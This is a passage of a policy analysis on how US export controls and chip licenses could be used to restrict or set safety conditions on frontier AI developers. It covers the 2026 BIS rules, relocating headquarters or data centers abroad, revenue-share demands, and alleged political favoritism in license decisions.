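The government still has several ways to restrict a model. BIS can send more letters like the one to Anthropic, though a court could find that they exceed its authority. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no permanent entry yet, and publish technical thresholds there. The same rules would then apply to all developers, and developers would know in advance which models need a license. The Treasury's sanctions powers are a weaker option, according to the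 Harvard Law Review essay, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

Published weights are much harder to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A developer could therefore put a model beyond the reach of an order like Lutnick's by publishing it, but doing so would give its most valuable product to its competitors.

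Without entry 4E091, BIS probably has the least power over weights that a foreign company trains abroad. An American developer that trains in Norway is still an American company, so moving only its chips abroad would not free it from US law.

### Would moving the headquarters help?

A developer that moved its headquarters to London could lose license-free access to chips in several countries. This is an inference from the wording of the two 2026 rules, neither of which mentions a developer that leaves the United States.

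| Location of the data center | Headquarters in the United States | Headquarters in London |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Japan or India | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | No license if the shipper reports | License |
| United Arab Emirates | No license if the company is on the approved list | Probably a license |
| Saudi Arabia | License | License |

In the five countries in the second row, a developer could, on a literal reading, create a new parent company in London and keep the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, as long as the company receiving the chips still had its headquarters in San Francisco. But that company would still be under US law, so the developer would gain little.

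A company that moved its headquarters out of the United States would not automatically come off the approved list for the UAE. But the Federal Register rule approves OpenAI, xAI and six others as "U.S.-headquartered AI companies", and the company would no longer fit that description. It would also be odd for BIS to let OpenAI keep its approval after it left the United States while pressing G42 to become American.

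Leaving might also require the government's cooperation. A developer that built its models in the United States would have to send the weights and extensive technical knowledge abroad, and the Commerce Department could try to block the transfer with another "is informed" letter. The company would leave behind most of its data centers and would still have to obey American law when selling to American customers.

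The US government has less control over companies that were never American. A developer founded in London that trained its models in Norway would depend on American chip technology, but BIS would have less power over its staff and weights. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Stefanie Kam, a scholar at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, warned after the Anthropic order that sweeping controls could push innovation offshore. That is more likely to happen through new companies starting abroad than through OpenAI or Anthropic moving.

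### Could a developer do without American-controlled chips?

Buying from a European or Japanese chip designer would not be enough to avoid the EAR, because the foreign direct product rule would still cover any TSMC-made chip above the limits.

Using chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would not clearly avoid American control either. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating the EAR. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary license. An American developer that ignored the warning would be taking a large risk, because BIS could penalize it at home for using the chips abroad.

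Supply is also a problem. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. Even if each had matched an H100, the year's output would have equaled only about a ninth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Huawei's production may have grown since then, but the best Chinese chips are still scarce.

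A developer that switched would have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware, and American officials would probably treat the developer with more suspicion. An American developer would also still be subject to orders like Lutnick's, because he based his on the models and their users, not on the chips.

### Moving can add a second government

A foreign government has power over any server on its territory. Its courts can demand records or seize equipment, its police can enter the building, and its officials can hold up permits or a grid connection. A developer with data centers only in the United States does not face these risks from foreign governments.

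The host country might also want early access to models. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test its safeguards alongside the US government. A country that supplied several hundred megawatts to a developer could make such tests a condition of the power contract. But Conner leaves open whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could be unable to satisfy both governments.

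The two governments could also disagree about turning a model off. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Servers in Europe would not have been enough to keep Fable running, because Anthropic could still have shut it off from California. A European government would also have needed a copy of the weights and permission to run them. Anthropic would have been reluctant to give these, and BIS could have tried to forbid it from doing so.

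A host government can make it illegal for companies to comply with US orders. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies, including the European subsidiaries of American ones, to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not cover AI models. If the EU extended it to them, an American developer's French subsidiary could face penalties in Europe for complying with a US order, while the parent company could face penalties in the United States for not complying.

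How much a host government's demands matter depends on what the developer keeps in the country. OpenAI's site at Øvrebø held about 3 percent of its compute, so the company could probably redirect users elsewhere if Norway made unreasonable demands. A developer halfway through training its next model in Abu Dhabi would have much more to lose. In the example where an American condition lowers the value of every site by 30, a host government's demands could lower the foreign site's value by another 10, from 55 to 45, compared with 70 for the site at home.

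## Has Washington used chip licenses to set conditions on AI developers?

BIS issued three major rules on AI chips in 2026, in January, July and November. Most of their conditions concern who may use the chips and what the United States gets in return, and they bind chip sellers, data center operators and foreign governments more than AI developers. None of the conditions requires a frontier developer to test its AI models or make them safer.

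Individual licenses might go further. BIS keeps most of them confidential, so one could contain a safety condition unknown to outsiders, although a condition that made Google or Meta delay a model would be hard to keep secret.

### Who has to meet the conditions?

| Type of condition | Example | Who has to meet it | Effect on an American frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Physical protection of a data center | The operator | Applies if the developer runs the site |
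| Customer checks | A list of remote users from China and other restricted countries | The seller, with the operator's help | Little, unless it rents out compute |
| Reporting | Monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries | Whoever ships the chips | Applies if it ships its own chips |
| Investment | Matching investment in American data centers | The UAE | May give it more capacity to rent |
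| US supply | A cap on chip sales to China | The seller | Helps it get chips |
| Payment | A quarter of the revenue from certain sales to China | Nvidia, AMD and other sellers | None directly |
| Control of trained models | No transfer of model weights to undisclosed users | Cloud operators in China and their customers | None so far |

Reporting affects American developers most directly. Reports for the US-headquartered exclusion are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They presumably cover hardware, so BIS would learn little from them about how a developer trains or tests a model.

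Some conditions favor American companies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick limited the chips to data centers managed by approved American operators. This gave Gulf companies that wanted chips quickly a reason to bring in Microsoft or Oracle. The government relied on American cloud companies to look after the chips, and those companies gained customers as a result.

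### What must a seller promise in order to export to China?

The January 2026 rule contains the most detailed published conditions. It lets companies apply to sell China the H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with more memory, and similar chips. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and qualifies, while the newer B300 is far over the TPP limit.

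The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first to qualify. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that used that laboratory then lose the easier review until they find another.

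The seller must also show that its American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Under the 50 percent cap on sales to China, Nvidia can sell one H200 there for every two it has sold in the United States since the chip came out. As American developers move on to newer chips, that allowance will stop growing.

Other conditions apply to the data center in China. The seller has to describe the center's physical security, explain how it screens customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the data center rents out compute, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

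The condition on model weights comes closest to controlling an AI developer, because it restricts what a company can do with a model after training it on licensed chips. If BIS put the same condition in a license for Saudi Arabia, an American developer that trained a model there would need permission to share the weights with a new partner. BIS could have difficulty enforcing the condition because it would depend largely on what the foreign operator told the seller.

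Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*, citing The Information, reports that the buyers include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Chinese regulators have told companies to use Nvidia's chips only for training models and to serve those models on Chinese chips. This is a more direct order about how AI developers use their compute than any BIS has published for American developers, and Beijing did not need an export license to issue it.

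### Can the government charge for a license?

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips in China, in return for the licenses to make those sales. President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and that its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

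Trump asked for more in December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. He offered AMD, Intel and others the same terms.

The law appears to forbid the government from charging a percentage of chip revenue for an export license. Section 1756(c) of the Export Control Reform Act bars fees in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, not with the cost of the services the exporter used. A percentage of chip revenue has the same problem because it rises with the value of the sales.

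If a company cannot get the license without agreeing to share its revenue, it is a weak defense of the administration to say that the companies agreed and that nobody charged them for processing an application. In August 2025, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the arrangement was legal.

In January 2026, the government found another way to collect the money by imposing a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips alongside the new rule on sales to China. The rule requires chips from Taiwan to enter the United States before they go to China, so the seller pays the tariff on the way. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggests that this may let the government take its 25 percent without breaking the ban on license fees.

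The tariff may raise less than a quarter of the revenue from sales in China. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 when it entered the United States and sold it in China for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, while a quarter of the revenue would be $7,500. A court might still treat the tariff as a disguised export tax, since the rule requires the chips to pass through the United States. But someone would have to sue, and a chip seller that wants access to the Chinese market has little reason to challenge the arrangement that provides it.

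Neither payment came from a frontier developer, but they show that officials were willing to ask for something unrelated to how the chips would be used. Two large companies agreed despite serious doubts about whether the demand was legal. A developer that needed a license could be just as reluctant to challenge a safety condition in court.

### How could officials use their discretion?

BIS has enough discretion to ask for much more than it has so far. To join the UAE approved list, for example, a company must pass a test that covers national security, foreign policy, and whether the company can comply and has done so in the past. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the rule does not specify what information to submit. Officials could ask how an applicant protects its model weights, or whether it lets the government test its models, and the applicant would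 have difficulty arguing that the question was irrelevant.

Anthropic is not on the list and would have to ask Lutnick to add it. He had ordered the company to withdraw two models four weeks before the list came out. Even if he never mentioned that dispute, Anthropic would probably hesitate to start another while its application was pending.

The rules can also change quickly. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their affiliates. By November, after a trade truce with China, it had suspended the change for a year. BIS can add countries to the license requirement or take companies off an approved list. A company that has just signed a lease abroad may therefore want to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department even if it needs no license today.

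US officials have already gotten something they wanted by delaying licenses. The Commerce Department reportedly approved chips for the Gulf only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This is the best evidence that withholding licenses works, but the UAE had few other sources of comparable chips, while an American developer can usually build in Texas or Norway instead of the Gulf.

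It is harder to tell whether developers change their behavior without being asked. A company might agree to a government test partly because it expects to need a license next year, and nobody outside the company would know. Licensing may therefore influence developers even if no license includes a written safety condition.

### Why has the government asked for so little?

The administration wants American companies to sell AI abroad. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, AI models and applications for particular foreign markets. Groups that the Commerce Department selects can get federal loans, guarantees and insurance, as well as help from American diplomats.

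A frontier developer could join such a group and supply the models. If officials then refused it chips for a data center in Riyadh, they would undermine the government's own program, cost Nvidia or AMD a sale, and perhaps give a Chinese supplier an opening. A developer that knows this may doubt that officials would carry out a threat to refuse.

The program could set conditions on developers, since the order requires each package to include measures for the security of AI models and systems. The Commerce Department could interpret that requirement to include tests for dangerous capabilities. But the program's support, including loans, is optional, so a developer that disliked the tests could export without it.

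Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. Buyers that know the terms in advance can plan around them. If Soliman is right, the government could attach more conditions to chip licenses without losing many sales, at least as long as the terms stay predictable.

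BIS has also given up some of its bargaining power to speed up exports. Just Security points out that the security conditions on earlier Gulf shipments were part of the licenses, so they no longer apply to companies that can receive chips without one. The November 2026 rule has since restored a limit on large Chinese customers. But OpenAI and G42 no longer have to apply for licenses, so BIS cannot use the application process to set new terms for them.

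The UAE list also ended debate inside the government over licenses for G42. Earlier licenses were contentious, but a former Commerce official told Reuters that the new system leaves no room for such debate (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). An official who wanted safety commitments from a tenant in Abu Dhabi could once have raised the matter whenever a license came up for review, but would now have to persuade the Commerce Department to change the list.

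Washington's trade policy may even help developers avoid regulation. *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has accused AI companies of turning disputed regulatory questions into trade concessions, away from public scrutiny. By that account, the companies are using the government's bargaining power against other countries' rules.

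When the administration wanted safety measures from developers, it mostly used means other than chip licenses. It set up a voluntary framework for early access to models, and in June 2026 it used export law directly against Anthropic's models. According to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026), by August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while large technology companies pitched ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. Federal contracts may give officials more influence over American developers than chip licenses do, because a developer cannot replace the government as a customer by building data centers in Norway.

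### What does the law allow?

The Export Control Reform Act says the government should use export controls only as far as necessary to protect national security, advance American foreign policy or meet international obligations. The government must also consider the effect on the American economy. Congress wrote these limits as a statement of policy, and courts usually give the executive branch a lot of room to decide what national security requires.

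The Act also gives BIS broad powers. In the January rule, BIS cites its authority to regulate exports and to take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, as long as no other law prohibits it. Those powers easily cover a condition that keeps model weights away from a foreign intelligence service, but BIS would find it much harder to justify requiring a developer to protect children or pay displaced workers, even if that were good policy.

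An agency issuing a new rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Act exempts BIS from these requirements. The January and July rules took effect without a comment period, and in November BIS invited comments on a rule that was already in force.

The exemption prevents buyers from using a two-month warning to stockpile chips before a restriction begins. That does little to justify exempting the UAE rule, which loosened controls. A comment period would have let Anthropic or CoreWeave ask why they were not on the list, and BIS would have had to answer. It would also have put the government's reasons on the record before the chips shipped.

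Congress provides some of the missing oversight. In July 2026, Senator Warren used a statutory power to demand information about chip controls on China (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Such a demand can expose a bad decision, but it does not reverse one or help a company waiting for chips.

### Do licenses reward political closeness?

Officials could use their discretion over licenses to favor friends as well as to improve safety. Warren raises this objection about MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. In one sentence of the July rule, BIS promised to review MGX's license applications favorably.

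MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company, World Liberty Financial. That brought the new currency a lot of business, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. Senator Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls* (2026) that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million from the deal.

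The following month she wrote to Lutnick, citing Politico, that the administration had overruled career staff who advised against moving the UAE to country group A:5 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The UAE is the only country in that group that belongs to none of the international export control arrangements. She asked what analysis his department had done and whether other departments had objected.

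The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran. Benzinga's *Elizabeth Warren Calls It Corruption* (2026) reports that the White House denied any conflict of interest months earlier, when the stake in World Liberty became public. That denial was about the investment and did not cover the later promise to MGX.

CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced it, but the rule would be unlikely to mention them even if they had. Politico's account of the overruled staff is more informative. If it is right, the specialists who normally judge the risk of diversion disagreed with the decision, so something else outweighed their advice, though not necessarily the president's finances. House Oversight Democrats have asked for a review of whether outside financial interests affected the earlier chip licenses, and whether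 the White House or the Commerce Department decided to start approving them.

For American developers, the approved list is a more direct test than MGX's investments. MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only OpenAI is on the list, so sharing an investor does not explain which companies were approved. Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon at the time and had just settled its dispute with Lutnick. Its absence could be a punishment, or it may have had no plans to install chips in the UAE. Either way, other companies may conclude that quarreling publicly with the administration is risky.

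Chip sellers may have influence too. A letter from members of Congress, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on November 11, cites reports about the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case reportedly moved to the Justice Department and then changed after Nvidia representatives spoke to Commerce officials. If the reports are accurate, a large seller influenced how the government enforced rules against its own customer.

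### Who was in charge of the November 2026 rule?

It was highly unusual for the Treasury Department and the National Security Council to write the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

BIS announced the rule during an open dispute. International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal as Nvidia Faces Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized delays in restricting Megaspeed and said the Commerce Department controlled the process. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published before the rule came out, reported that the department was finishing it. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had a draft and the others rewrote it, or if Commerce wanted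 companies to blame someone else for an unpopular rule.

The rule is probably valid despite its unusual authorship, because BIS issued it under its own legal authority. But that authorship makes the government harder to bargain with. A developer that reached an understanding with BIS about a site in Malaysia could find that the Treasury wanted something different. The division between agencies also makes it harder for officials to get a lasting promise from a developer, since they may not be able to guarantee what they offer in return.

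### What would a lawful link between chips and safety require?

BIS could probably attach a safety condition to a chip license if the condition addressed a national security risk at the foreign site. Suppose Humain wanted chips for a data center in Saudi Arabia that an American developer would rent. BIS could require the developer to let the government test a new model's hacking ability before sending the weights there. The risk of the weights being stolen abroad would justify the test, and BIS could withhold the next shipment of chips if the developer didn't comply.

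The developer would not be the license applicant, so the seller would have to get the developer's written commitment. The January rule already uses this method for Chinese cloud companies and their customers. The condition could not require payment for the license, and it would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only models on the licensed chips. Requiring the developer to test every model it runs in Texas, for example, would have little to do with the export.

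A testing requirement attached to chip licenses would affect few developers, because most places where they want to build require no license. BIS could cover more developers without bringing back worldwide licensing by attaching the same terms to the UAE approved list and to the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries. The exemption already requires monthly reports, so a testing requirement would add to existing conditions. Developers could still avoid it by building in Norway, Japan or India.

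The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to an official policy of using chip licenses to set conditions on AI developers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies and countries that accepted "safety and security mitigations" could obtain the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips. In practice, these mitigations mainly protected chips and model weights from theft and misuse, and did not require developers to show that their models were safe for the public.

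In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use access to compute to enforce rules on AI, because chips are easy to count and few companies make them. They also warned that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe went further in *Chips for Peace* (2024), proposing an alliance of countries that would regulate the safety of their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use export controls to keep countries outside the alliance from undercutting them. His plan would deal with the problem of Norway and Japan, since a developer would face similar safety rules in every member country. But those governments would have to pass such rules, and the United States would first have to adopt a binding safety law of its own.
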